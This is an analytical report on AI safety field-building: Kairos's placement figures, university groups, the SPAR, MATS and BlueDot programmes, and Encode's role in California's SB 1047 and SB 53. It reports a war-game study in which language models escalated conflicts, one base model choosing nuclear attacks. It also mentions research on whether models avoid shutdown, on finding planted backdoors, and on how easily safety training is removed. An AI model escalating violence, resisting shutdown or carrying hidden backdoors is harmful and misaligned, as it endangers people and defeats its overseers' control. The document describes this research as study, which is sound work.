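In September 2026 Kairos reported that around 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after joining its programmes. It used an AI agent to search all its past participants for those now working in the field. Kairos staff then checked each result by hand to confirm the job and decide whether the employer was "mission-aligned", which they describe as a relatively high bar. Kairos calls the review "shallow" and the figure conservative. The figure could well be too low, since an automated search will miss people who don't publish their careers online.

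Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 came through campus groups. The figure covers all its programmes, including SPAR, a remote research programme that is much larger than Pathfinder and accepts people with no connection to a group. Pathfinder's participants are organisers, so an ordinary member who attended a group's dinners for two years and then joined a safety nonprofit would be counted only if they also joined a Kairos programme.

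The announcement also omits the total number of participants. Kairos' *General Expression of Interest (EOI)*, a recruitment advert, claims that its main programmes trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years. On that basis, no more than about 8% have taken such jobs so far. Many took part recently or are still studying, so the percentage should rise. Even 8% might be impressive for a part-time programme, but we can't judge without knowing how many similar people found these jobs without Kairos.

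Kairos believes that it caused a large fraction of the 80 moves. It gives three reasons: it reaches people early, many of them had no contact with any other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after its programmes. The first reason fits Pathfinder poorly, because applicants must already be able to explain the main risks of AI to a beginner. The second doesn't show that Kairos was necessary, because someone who had used only Kairos might otherwise have found BlueDot's free online course. The surveys could be better evidence, especially if they show people becoming interested during a programme, but Kairos didn't include the results in its announcement.

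People also find it hard to estimate what they would have achieved without help. On the Pathfinder website, an organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil says that without the programme his group would not have existed, and that if it had, it would have been "around 5 times less impactful". The help may well have been essential, but he has no way to measure the factor of five.

Kairos claims that the most promising participants now take five to nine months to make a difference, but it bases this on a subset of participants and says it is hard to be precise about who belongs in it. If staff judge promise partly by how quickly someone acts, the most promising people will look fast by definition. Chin and Rodskog, who are also in the movement, similarly write that it is "not uncommon" for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. Neither source gives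 a figure for the typical member, who may take several years or never enter the field.

### Where Georgia Tech's members went

Khire and colleagues give an unusually full account of one group. In the 2025–26 academic year, more than 15 of its members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. They call it an outlier year, so other groups should expect fewer such placements. They also report how many people applied and how many got in, so readers can see how much the success rate depends on who is counted.

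| Whom one counts | Number | 15 placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the introductory courses | 359 | 4% |
| People admitted to the courses | About 169 | 9% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15% to 30% |

A group that wanted to impress a funder could cite the last row, and a critic could cite the first. None of the rows gives a true success rate, because some of the people who found positions probably joined before that year, and many who joined that year haven't started looking. About one in six of those admitted weren't students.

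Most people leave without going further. Attendance at the technical course had fallen to about half by the end. The group also ran intensive study cohorts for about 40 people, only two of whom still work with it. The organisers closed these cohorts because they decided that such a demanding curriculum needs more personal contact, and they now run self-contained workshops of two to three hours instead. They also recommend that organisers meet more people one to one. Parv, for instance, joined the team after a dinner with another organiser, then completed the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

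The destinations that Khire and colleagues list are varied, but they don't say how many people went to each:

- Research training and fellowships include MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows programme, ERA, Pivotal and many SPAR projects.
- Policy positions include the Horizon Fellowship, the think tanks IAPS and the American Enterprise Institute, and the Georgia House of Representatives.
- Other places include METR and an alignment team at Meta, and at least one member received a grant from Coefficient Giving.

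Much of Georgia Tech's list is further training. A SPAR project or a few months at MATS may lead to a job in AI safety, but a student can also finish either one and go to work in finance. The list includes no doctoral programmes, perhaps because many of the people the group admits are already graduate students. Kairos counted only full-time jobs, so its 80 isn't comparable with Georgia Tech's 15. MIT's group says it has sent people to AI companies and the US government but gives no numbers.

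Jobs at AI companies are the hardest to count as successes, even apart from the conflict of interest they may create. Some involve making AI systems safer, but others involve making them more powerful, which many people in the movement think brings the danger closer. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter worried that field-building leads people into jobs making AI more powerful. Another replied that field-building could often do this and still do more good than harm. If 10,000 people were making AI more capable and 1,000 were making it safer, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

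The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the ratio is what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, everyone working on safety loses that year. The available figures cover MATS, not campus groups, and they differ. One commenter, citing MATS's analysis of its alumni, counted three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety, excluding independent researchers. A reply that appears to come from MATS gave a ratio of one in capabilities for every eight in safety, about four times as high. Either figure would mean that most MATS alumni work on safety. Campus groups could easily publish the same split for their own alumni.

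### Comparing students on either side of the line

A better test would compare students a group narrowly admitted with students it narrowly rejected. Both sets would have wanted to join and would have had similar grades, experience and interest in AI safety. If 20% of the admitted students and 15% of the rejected ones were working in the field three years later, membership would have changed about five careers per 100 students admitted. If the percentages were equal, the group would have been selecting people who were going to enter the field anyway.

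Georgia Tech had good conditions for such a study in autumn 2025, because chance decided many of the cases near the admissions cutoff. Its technical course had 150 applications for about 58 places, and its policy course had 94 for about 22. The organisers say that their selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants for lack of space.

One group would be too small for this. Even if the true rates were 20% for admitted students and 10% for rejected ones, a much larger effect than in the example above, a study would need about 200 students on each side of the admission line to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten groups could provide enough if each contributed 20 students from each side. Kairos might be able to run the study alone for SPAR, which had 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept over 500 people. But that would measure the effect of a research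 programme, which could be quite different from the effect of joining a club.

Some rejected students would take another course instead, and researchers should keep them in the comparison. The result would measure how much the group adds to what students can already get elsewhere, which a funder needs to know before paying for another group, but it would understate what all the programmes achieve together.

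Neither Kairos nor Bergal offers this kind of comparison, and no campus group seems to have published one. Groups already have the application forms, so most of the work would be finding out what the rejected applicants are doing now. That seems a small effort given how much the movement spends on career changes.

### Students who leave university early

Kairos says that more people in its programmes are making "highly risky" moves into AI safety, such as dropping out of university. It attributes these moves mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, but doesn't say how many people have made them or how many of those people came from campus groups.

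Most of the stories Bergal collected are about taking time off, which is much less drastic. Max Nadeau took a semester off to intern at Redwood Research, then graduated and joined what is now Coefficient Giving. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety and found she didn't want to do research. She later founded The Curve, an AI conference. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate, joined MATS and then founded Apollo Research. Kaufman took time off from Harvard to stay at Redwood and has worked there since.

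Whether dropping out is wise depends partly on how soon one expects AI to transform the world. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post, who expects this around 2028, guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never match AI systems at research. On that view, a student who waits three years for a degree may have nothing left to contribute. Others replied that the field also needs people in policy and communications, and that some students have done useful work within a year of starting. If the forecast is wrong, a student who drops out could be looking for ordinary work in 2032 without a degree.

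A leave of absence looks like the better choice for most students who are tempted to drop out. Weinberg learned in one semester that research didn't suit her, and she could have gone back to her course. Success stories are a poor guide to the risk, because Bergal chose people who are doing well and Kairos counted people who had found jobs. Neither account would include a student who dropped out and failed to find work in the field.

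Another commenter suggested a kind of insurance for people who leave secure careers to start field-building projects. The funder would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to anyone who tried, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter thought few people would need the money. Making the same offer to students who drop out would cost more, because a 20-year-old without a degree has less to fall back on. But organisations that benefit when students take this risk should bear some of it.

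### Talent Commons

Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database that would let organisations find promising people in one another's programmes. Participating organisations would contribute records of their participants and job applicants, with those people's consent. Organisers and hiring managers could then search all the records at once, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. The first pilot involved MATS, the research centre Constellation and Kairos's own programmes. Kairos hopes the database will become the standard way to find candidates, and that it could later support a single application form for several programmes.

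The movement has shared people's details before. *Fill out this census*, which asks anyone interested in reducing risks from AI to enter their details, mentions an earlier survey whose results went to more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders. People described themselves in both, whereas Talent Commons would also include information that programmes hold about them.

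A database of applicants could help students a good deal if employers search it. Selection for these programmes is unreliable, and someone whom one programme rejected for lack of space might suit another well. Applications also take a lot of time. One applicant spent 22 hours applying to MATS without getting in, and a database might have let other employers consider that work. Students at small universities, who lack Harvard's retreats and guest speakers, have the most to gain.

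Kairos says people will always be able to see everything on their Talent Commons profiles, add to it, or leave the system at any time. These are better terms than most job applicants get, since employers rarely show candidates their notes. Even so, consent means less when the organisation asking for it runs the programmes a student wants to join. If most employers come to rely on Talent Commons, someone who leaves could miss out on a job. A poor impression at 19 could also follow a student from one programme to the next, whereas separate applications give people a fresh start. Kairos doesn't say whether candidates can remove an assessment they think is unfair without leaving the system altogether.

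Kairos's job advert *Head of Talent Operations* describes a role that combines running Talent Commons with recruiting for organisations across the field, matching people from Kairos's programmes to jobs, and making grants. Whoever holds the role will have a lot of influence over careers. A student who had annoyed that person would have good reason to worry, however fair the person tried to be. Kairos could reduce the problem by giving the grantmaking to someone else and letting candidates challenge what others write about them.

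Kairos also wants to use the database to track the effects of field-building programmes. If the records include both participants and rejected applicants, Talent Commons could supply much of the data needed to compare applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected. Researchers would have to follow up people who opted out of the database, since those who lose interest in AI safety have the least reason to stay in it. They could do the analysis without names, and students could agree to it separately from letting employers see their profiles.

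## How far students shape the research

Students can influence AI safety research by working on questions set by others, choosing their own questions, or building organisations that decide what other people work on. Campus groups and their members have done all three, although professionals now run the most successful organisations they started.

### A war game played by language models

Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment, was one of three equal lead authors of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024). The researchers studied what might happen if governments let AI systems conduct foreign policy. They put eight AI agents in charge of eight invented countries, some of which wanted to preserve the existing world order and others to change it. In each simulation, the same language model controlled all eight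 agents.

Each simulation lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On every turn, an agent wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating a trade deal to launching a nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences before the next turn. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

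They scored each action by its severity. De-escalation counted for −2, posturing for 4, non-violent escalation for 12, violent escalation for 28 and nuclear escalation for 60. An agent's score for a day was the total for its actions. These are the averages for the calm scenario:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear share of actions | Nuclear share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
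| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

The score can be misleading because it depends on how many actions a model takes as well as how severe they are. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score, but its actions were violent more often than GPT-3.5's. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 because it took fewer than half as many actions.

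GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that has not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it." as its reason for a nuclear attack. No company would offer this version to a government, but Rivera and colleagues included it in their study partly because other researchers had found safety training fairly easy to remove.

All five models escalated at the start, even in the calm scenario, and all built up their armed forces. The evidence that they kept escalating is weaker. Escalation scores were higher at the end than at the beginning in every condition, but most differences were not statistically significant. The largest increase was GPT-3.5's in the calm scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper calls this a 256% increase, but the correct figure is 156%, since the final score is 2.56 times the original.

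Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They gave some countries conflicting aims, so even the calm scenario contained reasons to fight. Different instructions could have made the agents more or less aggressive. The models are also several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

The students' contribution to this paper is easier to establish than any student group's. Mukobi had only recently finished his undergraduate degree, and Juan-Pablo Rivera was at Georgia Tech, which also had an AI safety group. The paper credits neither that group nor Mukobi's, Stanford AI Alignment. Its other authors included Jacquelyn Schneider, from a wargaming centre at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Max Lamparth, whom the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) partly funded. Stanford AI Alignment may have helped Mukobi find the subject or his collaborators, but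 the paper is good evidence only of what one of the group's members went on to do.

The question was fairly new. The Pentagon had begun testing language models for military planning in 2023, and Rivera and colleagues found only qualitative research on such uses. Their work also reached people outside the AI safety movement. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarised it for policymakers in May. The conference version, Rivera, Mukobi and Reuel (2024), appeared a month later at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where many AI ethicists publish. The paper therefore went through the kind of academic review that Paul Edwards wanted the field to use more.

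Other researchers have since studied the subject. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines how users might control escalation. It cites the 2024 study, a benchmark of models' diplomatic preferences, and a comparison of models with expert human players, which Rivera and colleagues had said the field needed. A master's student in conflict resolution at Brandeis University is studying whether models escalate differently when they receive information in different languages, according to Arnold (2026), in *Geeking Out With...Joseph Getto*. The students who worked on the 2024 paper therefore seem to have helped establish a small line of research, though the Pentagon's interest would probably have led someone to start it before long.

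### What Georgia Tech's group has published

Georgia Tech credits members of its AI Safety Initiative with 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. The group is entirely student-run, with a few professors as advisers. Three of its papers from 2025 concern interpretability:

- Yixiong Hao, the group's co-director, led a study of contrastive activation engineering. A researcher compares a model's internal activity on contrasting examples, such as polite and rude replies, and then adds the difference while the model is writing, to push it in one direction. The team found that this can work on text similar to the examples but has clear limits beyond it. Larger models lost less of their general ability when steered.
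- Stepan Shabalin worked with Google DeepMind researchers on Gemma-1 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. When a model infers a task from a few examples, it forms a pattern of activity that represents the task, and the team found that a small number of features could approximate this pattern.
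- Shabalin, Hao and Ayush Panda applied similar methods to Flux 1, a model that generates images, and extracted features that people could understand.

These papers mostly extended methods that professional researchers had already developed. The work is still useful, and Hao's finding about the limits of steering could keep people from relying on steering too much. A member of the group posted Georgia Tech's announcement, which calls the research "groundbreaking" but gives no figures for how well the methods worked. It also says that the students would present at workshops held during the conferences. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main programme, so the total of 13 papers may overstate the group's achievement if it includes workshop papers.

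The group has had more trouble getting ordinary members to do research. Khire and colleagues describe giving students project ideas, sorting them into teams and mentoring them directly. They expect only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Participants and organisers mainly blamed a lack of time. The organisers also asked students to pick mentors from SPAR's project list, propose ideas or follow-ups, and spend one or two weeks testing those ideas. They offered to help students contact outside mentors afterwards, but nobody pursued a project independently.

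This suggests that a list of open questions isn't enough, and that a group also needs people with time to supervise. It doesn't show that students lack ideas, because a two-week trial is short and most undergraduates in any subject would struggle to design a research project without a supervisor.

Student organisers disagree about how much to invest in beginners. In the discussion of Hao and Mahajan's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), an organiser at the University of Chicago said that giving first-year students their first research experience was among the most valuable things a group could do. The organiser thought it might make them employable in AI safety a year sooner, though they would still need three years or more. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure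 to research. They thought a first published paper on AI safety would help more.

Hao told Georgia Tech that he could do little directly in the next three to five years, and had more influence by "convincing smart people to work on neglected problems".

### SPAR, from one Berkeley term to 6,000 applications

Students have probably influenced research more by setting up mentoring programmes than by writing papers. The clearest example is SPAR, which began in spring 2023, when organisers of Berkeley's AI safety club persuaded 12 researchers, from organisations including Anthropic and Redwood Research, to supervise students. The organisers took the name and many of their materials from a programme at Stanford AI Alignment. Mentors accepted 38 of the 96 applicants, and more than half of those accepted came from outside Berkeley. The organisers had no funding for the programme, and one person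 did most of the work.

The first round led to a study of whether language models would avoid being shut down, and to a paper on using GPT-4 against misinformation, which a workshop for student research accepted. The Berkeley organisers worked with the clubs at Georgia Tech and Stanford on the next round, so Hao and Mahajan say their group "helped build" SPAR.

Professionals took over SPAR within two years, when Kairos adopted the programme during its fifth round. The first round under Kairos's management began in February 2025 (*Apply to be a mentor in SPAR*), and more than 160 people took part (*Attend SPAR's virtual demo day*, 2025). A year later SPAR was offering over 130 projects and had added biosecurity to its subjects (*SPAR Spring 2026*).

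Applications to SPAR then rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones rose too. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least one in twelve, whereas the Berkeley students had accepted two in five. SPAR now lets many more students do research than it did in 2023, but each applicant is much less likely to get a place.

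### MATS and BlueDot Impact

Students had less to do with the origins of MATS. It began in late 2021 as a project of SERI, which two professors led. Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who had worked on hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, ran an early round. The organisers asked discussion leaders on the online course from Cambridge to recommend participants. Those who got in were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks explaining and extending an existing piece of research.

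Evan Hubinger was the only mentor for the first MATS cohort. He chose the pieces that participants could work on, judged the results and decided who could continue. Those who continued would then work on problems from his list. For the second cohort, MATS recruited more mentors, including Beth Barnes and John Wentworth.

Open Philanthropy first gave $195,000 for MATS, which it described as a two-month programme for students. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records just over $1 million for the second cohort. Its descriptions of two later grants, worth $2.64 million in total, name the nonprofit AI Safety Support as MATS's partner instead of Stanford's initiative, SERI. Those grants came after June 2023, so MATS had probably left SERI within about two years of starting. MATS is now independent, and Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith lead it. MATS says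 that Kidd has a doctorate in physics and once did alignment research for SERI.

BlueDot Impact became professional fastest. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact* says BlueDot came from "a Cambridge student group", and the organisation itself traces its history to reading groups at the university in 2021. But EA Cambridge, the club that ran them, already had graduates working full-time by 2022.

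Jamie Bernardi, one of BlueDot's founders, recalls in the Johnian, a Cambridge college's alumni magazine, that he had spent four years working his way into the field and wanted others to have a quicker route. He began running the courses in 2021, intending to continue his own research, but demand grew so quickly that the courses took over. He and his colleagues founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a grant from a philanthropic foundation. The people who had built the programme went on to run it professionally, whereas SPAR passed to a new organisation.

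BlueDot probably has a large influence on research, because many people first learn from its courses which problems researchers consider important. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. It has also given $12.6 million in grants so far.

The three organisations also depend on one another. MATS found its first participants through the course that BlueDot later took over, and it lists Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, as a mentor. A student who finds one organisation can easily find the others, but a newcomer could find it hard to discover a question that all three overlook.

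### How a mentorship programme sets an agenda

A research programme such as SPAR matches students with questions in several steps, and people other than students control most of them:

1. A funder decides to pay for the programme. Coefficient Giving does this for SPAR through its grant to Kairos.
2. The programme's staff decide which subjects it covers and who can be a mentor.
3. Mentors propose projects and say what skills each one needs.
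4. Students choose which projects to apply for.
5. Mentors choose among the applicants.

Funders indirectly influence who becomes a mentor, because they also pay for many of the organisations where mentors work. They don't usually pick mentors by name, but a researcher whose work Coefficient Giving dislikes may have trouble staying in the field long enough to become one.

Students have some power at the fourth step, since a project that no student wants to work on won't happen. But this power has weakened as SPAR has become more popular. Berkeley's first round had about two and a half applicants for each place, whereas the latest has up to 12. Students can still avoid a particular project, but most mentors can now find somebody to work on whatever they propose.

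Research questions can also change after a project starts. Leon Lang, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, offered SPAR's first students a project on how agents trained by reinforcement learning might evade shutdown. The team's published study instead tested language models by giving them written scenarios. It is unclear whether Lang or the students suggested the change, but a team that runs experiments every week has many chances to shape them.

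MATS's organisers wrote in 2022 that they generally preferred participants to spend the first few months working on an established mentor's agenda rather than their own. They thought participants would learn fastest this way and could be useful as research assistants immediately. In the longer run, they wanted participants to develop original agendas and become mentors themselves.

University laboratories often work like this too. A new doctoral student in biology usually starts on a question that a professor has chosen and a public agency has funded, and few people would call this exploitation. But more people independently decide which questions to pursue in biology than in AI safety. A biologist whose idea one funder rejects can often apply to another, and professors with permanent posts can keep working on unfashionable questions. AI safety has one dominant donor and fewer permanent posts.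 MATS's organisers deliberately supported several research agendas to reduce the risk of everyone being wrong in the same way, but having many mentors offers less protection if they all rely on the same donor.

Students can also quickly start proposing projects themselves. SPAR accepts graduate students as mentors. Marius Hobbhahn, who went from a doctorate to MATS and then Apollo Research, supervised a project in SPAR's first round on finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. At Georgia Tech, doctoral student Glenn Matlin joined the AI Safety Initiative, recruited its undergraduates for his own projects and won a place at MATS. Khire and colleagues report that he is now starting an organisation to study which training data give language models their personas.

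The two cases suggest that students mostly carry out an existing research agenda while they are beginners, and that a few of them help to set it soon afterwards. Doctoral students are much better placed to help set it than undergraduates, because they already have research skills and often have their own ideas. A typical reading group member has very little say in what the field studies, apart from choosing which mentor to apply to.

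### Courses, professors and a possible research centre

Students have had some effect on what universities teach. At Stanford, students led a seminar for credit before the computer science department offered its own class on alignment. Berkeley's group also ran a course for credit, which it required SPAR participants from the university to take if they didn't already know the subject. Berkeley students could also earn credit for their SPAR research through Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who was the group's faculty adviser.

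It is hard to say how much the students caused. Stanford's new class followed the release of ChatGPT, which had made the subject much harder for any computer science department to ignore. Stephen Luby, who taught the course on human extinction, had also rearranged his lessons on AI to help students see the more immediate risks, according to the Anchorage Daily News. University researchers can also start such courses themselves. Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A* describes a course in which students debate readings on safety and alignment, from academic papers to reports by Anthropic. Debate is a good way to teach such a disputed subject, and campus groups could copy it.

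Georgia Tech offers the best evidence that students can change a university. In 2025 Hao and Mahajan wrote that no professors there had been actively interested in AI safety, which left the student group short of mentors. They began asking professors to supervise projects, while experienced student organisers managed the teams. More than 30 students responded to their first call, and six projects ran that summer.

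To get professors' attention, the group also designed a half-day crisis simulation with the university's Model UN club. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes the event, in which professors and other researchers played governments and AI companies facing cyberattacks and a possible biological attack. Hao and Mahajan found that it was one of the few events that attracted senior professors, "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous".

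The following year, organisers met about eight more professors individually. According to Khire and colleagues, these meetings led to a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire and a project on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and also got the group a free conference room. More than six professors have said they would contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing has told the group to go ahead.

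These are verbal promises from professors the university already employs. A student group can't create a professorship, and Stanford's class relied on a postdoctoral researcher, whose post would normally be temporary. But if Georgia Tech's students get their centre opened, professors could keep supervising new students after the current organisers graduate, which a reading group or summer project can't offer. Those new students could ask people on their own campus for a research question instead of competing with thousands of others for a place at SPAR.

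## How students act on legislation and government

Students who want to change AI policy need a legislator who will listen. Encode has been much more successful at finding one than any other student-founded group. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Encode now says it contributed to AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

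A claim that a student group influenced legislation can mean several things. A group has access if legislators meet it or accept its help with a bill. It has set the agenda if legislators take up a subject because of its work. It has changed a provision if the text of a law would have been different without it. Access is easy to document because legislatures publish the names of a bill's supporters, but a changed provision is much harder to prove because most drafting happens in private.

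### From unpaid students to professional staff

Encode began as a network of unpaid students. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Revanur for a podcast, reports that Encode struggled to turn the volunteers' energy into results and decided instead to bring together groups that already had a stake in AI policy. These now include conservative family organisations, Hollywood actors, AI safety researchers and mothers whose children died after using AI companions.

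The youth of Encode's members was sometimes a handicap. A column in Jewish World Review reports that people at the California Capitol called them "backpack kids". Fortune (2025) described Encode in October 2025 as a three-person nonprofit. By the following summer, its website listed ten staff, including two co-executive directors, a general counsel and a director of California policy. Seven of the ten were in Washington.

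Encode is no longer student-led. In March 2026 its website described Revanur as "currently a senior at Stanford University", but her biography from that August refers to her studies in the past tense. Journalists called Encode "youth-led" in 2025, which was fair when its president was an undergraduate. It is now better described as a professional advocacy group founded by a school pupil.

Encode is also funded differently from the campus groups. It names seven donors, and Coefficient Giving is not among them. The Stanford Review points out that two of the seven, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, have ties to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The others are the Heising-Simons Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the Archewell Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the We Are Family Foundation. Encode presents these names as examples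 and gives no amounts, so the list doesn't show who pays for most of its work. It says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies, a rule that wouldn't exclude someone who had only invested in an AI company.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

In California, a legislator authors a bill, and outside organisations can sponsor it, which usually means they help draft it and lobby for it. In 2024 Encode Justice was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The others, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, were Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit.

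The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down, and submit their safeguards to outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state board would have overseen these rules.

Opponents told Fortune (2024) that the wording was too vague and that the bill regulated models when it should have regulated their uses, so a developer might be liable for what a customer did after modifying its model. They also feared the costs would fall hardest on start-ups and open-source developers, and that China would benefit. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this wasn't one of them. Wiener called the bill "light touch". Sunny Gandhi, then Encode's head of political affairs, admitted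 he hadn't expected such a large counter-attack.

Wiener then amended the bill in response to industry comments. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. Newsom vetoed it anyway. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

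It isn't clear how much of SB 1047 was Encode's work. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, describes Encode's founders as teenagers who wanted young people to have a voice on AI, and guesses that the Center for AI Safety supplied the technical expertise. Nathan Calvin, who later became Encode's general counsel, was defending the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the time. So at least some of Encode's expertise by 2025 came from another sponsor's staff rather than from students.

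Revanur argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that a later bill could succeed. Although advocates have an obvious reason to find value in a defeat, the sequence of events supports her. Newsom set up a working group of experts immediately after the veto, and its June 2025 report became the basis of Wiener's next bill.

### Who changed SB 53

That bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and its drafts make it a good test of Encode's influence. Encode sponsored it from an early stage, along with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The modest early text protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, which recorded no timely opposition.

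On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener amended the bill to require companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Encode welcomed the changes the next day, and Revanur said the bill reflected a "common-sense consensus". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed making the bill tougher in their first analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By their second analysis, in September, Wiener had accepted amendments that made it weaker in most respects.

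| Provision | 8 July | After the committee's July amendments | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Companies with the main duties | Any that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Maximum fine | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |
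| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporting the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) | Always | Always | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside a company | Public | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

The committee likely took the idea of audits from the governor's working group and from New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting a decision by that state's governor. The $100 million threshold likely came from Anthropic, which, the committee noted, had just used it in its own transparency proposal.

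The later changes often match what industry had requested. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to protecting contractors, to making companies describe their safety measures in "specific detail", and to letting the attorney general redefine which companies the law covered. By September the bill contained none of these provisions. The trade groups also asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, which they didn't get, and for a law based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, but the bill ended up depending even more on size.

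A match between a request and an amendment doesn't prove that the request caused the amendment. But the committee says Wiener narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that he eased the disclosure rules partly at the tech industry's request. Encode told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

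No change in the table can be traced to Encode in the same way. In July Encode publicly praised the bill's provisions on published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which survived in a weaker form. However, the working group had recommended all three, and companies including Anthropic were already publishing protocols voluntarily. Encode might also have written important parts of the bill before anyone else saw them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Encode helped draft SB 53 but doesn't say which parts.

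Legislators' accounts don't settle the question. *What They Are Saying*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, credits the working group with the bill's substance. It quotes eight supporters, none of them from Encode, and names Encode as a sponsor in the last line. Wiener told a San Francisco Public Press reporter that he couldn't recall key details of the last-minute changes to the whistleblower section. The committee gave the reporter no records of its communications with Wiener, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

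Encode helped build support for SB 53. It was one of the main organisers of a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups that wrote to Newsom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The coalition argued that similar rules for social media would have protected children. That argument probably made it easier for groups with little interest in AI catastrophes to join. But Anthropic and Meta also made positive statements about the bill, and a bill is much easier to sign when some of the companies it regulates can accept it.

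On this evidence, Encode had excellent access and probably helped set the agenda. SB 1047 forced Newsom to deal with frontier AI, and Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors. There is no good public evidence that Encode changed a particular provision of SB 53, and it couldn't keep the audits in the bill.

### What the law has achieved

Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* warned that companies would be caught breaking their own safety rules only if an insider spoke up. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest AI companies earn far more.

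An early dispute suggests that the law can still be useful to outsiders. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could act autonomously over long periods, and that this one could not, according to Fortune (2026). It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

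OpenAI may have been right about the model, but under SB 53 a company can now be fined for ignoring its framework, which was previously only a promise. This gives critics a reason to read these documents closely.

Revanur told Qureshi that the laws build "regulatory capacity" in states that could act quickly if the federal government does nothing. She doesn't claim that the published safety plans are the main benefit, since many companies already had them. California now has an office that must receive incident reports and, from 2027, summarise them for legislators each year. That is a real start, but the office is still far from being able to stop a dangerous model.

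### New York and Illinois

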